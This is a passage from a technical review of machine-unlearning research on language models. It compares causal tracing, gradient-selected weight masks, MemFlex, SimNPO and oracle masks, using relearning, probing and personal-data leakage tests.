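They then tried to bring the old knowledge back by retraining the edited models on the true sports of half of these athletes and testing them on the other half. One athlete's sport can't be inferred from another's, so any recovery in the second half must come from knowledge that was still in the model. The models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. This is good evidence that the choice of parts can affect how thoroughly an edit removes knowledge. But edits to random parts, to all MLP layers and to the whole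 model resisted relearning nearly as well as edits to the lookup layers, so much of the gap comes from how badly causal tracing did.

The clearest evidence on attribution patching comes from the models' activations. In one of the three models, probes could still read the original sport of every edited athlete at many layers, so the knowledge was intact even though the model no longer stated it.

### Models whose storage locations are known

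Nobody knows exactly which weights hold a fact in an ordinary language model, so it is hard to tell whether an unlearning method has found the right ones. Boglioni and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing in advance which weights would store the knowledge. They continued training two models, with one and seven billion weights, on a mixture of ordinary text and invented personal profiles. Training on the ordinary text could change every weight, but the profiles were split into six groups, and training on each group could change only its own random 5% of the weights in most layers. When each group could change only 1% or 2%, the models did not memorize enough of the profiles.

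Three of the groups then served as the data to forget, so the relevant facts were in a known 15% of the weights. Boglioni and colleagues measured how well an unlearning method found these weights using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the 15% shows more signs of a targeted change than a randomly chosen weight from the rest. A perfect method scores 1, and one that changes weights indiscriminately scores 0.5.

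MemFlex, one of the methods tested, finds the modules where the gradients for the forget data and the other data point in different directions, and changes only those modules. It scored between 0.500 and 0.501 in every test. SimNPO, which has no selection step, scored between 0.512 and 0.516. An "oracle" that was given the storage weights and changed only those scored about 0.91.

MemFlex could hardly have done well at this, because the storage weights were scattered at random, with roughly the same share in every module. But its changes were no more precise within the modules it chose. Real training may also store facts less randomly. Even so, the result fits the lack of specificity in SNIP scores for refusal, since weights that store none of a fact can have large gradients for it.

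Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned each unlearned model on other personal data and asked it up to 200 times about each of the 100 people it was meant to forget. After MemFlex, the models revealed email addresses for a large share of these people. They revealed fewer after SimNPO and the fewest after the oracle. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO and the oracle were equally resistant to leaks. Unexpectedly, the larger model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex.

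Knowing the true location therefore seems to help, at least for some kinds of data. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the oracle and SimNPO also used different loss functions. Training a random 15% of the weights with the oracle's loss would have shown how much the location contributed.

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, a 2025 paper by Lee, Hwang and colleagues, addresses the same question in ordinary models. According to Boglioni and colleagues, it found that successful unlearning does not depend causally on changing the weights that localization methods select. Hase and colleagues had found much the same for editing facts. This is compatible with the oracle's success, since the weights a localization method selects may not be the ones that store the fact.

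### What the selection is useful for

The best argument for choosing weights by gradient is that it can limit damage to other abilities. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the model lost 1.5 points of its knowledge of other athletes when every weight could change, and none when only the gradient-selected weights could. Gradient selection also left its general knowledge 0.7 points higher, but both differences are small.

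In Boglioni and colleagues' seven-billion-weight model, accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by 25 to 31 points after SimNPO but by at most 1.5 points after MemFlex. In the smaller model, it fell by less than 3 points after either method. Some of MemFlex's advantage may come from its loss function, or simply from changing fewer weights, which a random mask would also do.

MemFlex damaged the model's knowledge of facts it was supposed to keep. After the smaller model had forgotten the email addresses, its top choice for the next word or word piece was still correct 98% of the time on the facts to be kept, but the probability it gave to the correct answers had dropped to 1.7%, compared with 99.9% with the oracle. A test that checks only the model's top choice would have missed this damage.

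Selecting weights does little to reduce computing time. Fan and colleagues report 2.66 minutes for SalUn, 2.64 minutes for random labelling without a mask and 43.29 minutes for retraining from scratch, so nearly all the time saved comes from not retraining. SalUn has to compute gradients for every weight to build its mask, and the usual software then computes them all again at each training step before the mask discards half. A mask that selects few weights can still save storage, because a company only has to keep the changed weights for each edited version of a model.

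None of these experiments shows that selecting weights by gradient removes knowledge more deeply than random selection or no selection. Habbati and colleagues conclude that deeper removal requires an objective that acts on the activations themselves. *WSS-CL* (Tran and Le, 2025) combines both approaches for image classifiers. It scales each weight's update by a smooth function of its gradient instead of using a yes-or-no mask, and it trains the network to push the activations of forgotten images away from those of the remaining ones. That separation could make the forgotten images easier for a linear probe to identify.

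Boglioni and colleagues suggest planning for removal before training starts. A developer who has to train on sensitive data could confine it to chosen weights from the beginning, as the researchers did with invented profiles, and would then know where to find it. This would not help with models that already exist, and the developer would have to recognise the sensitive data before training.
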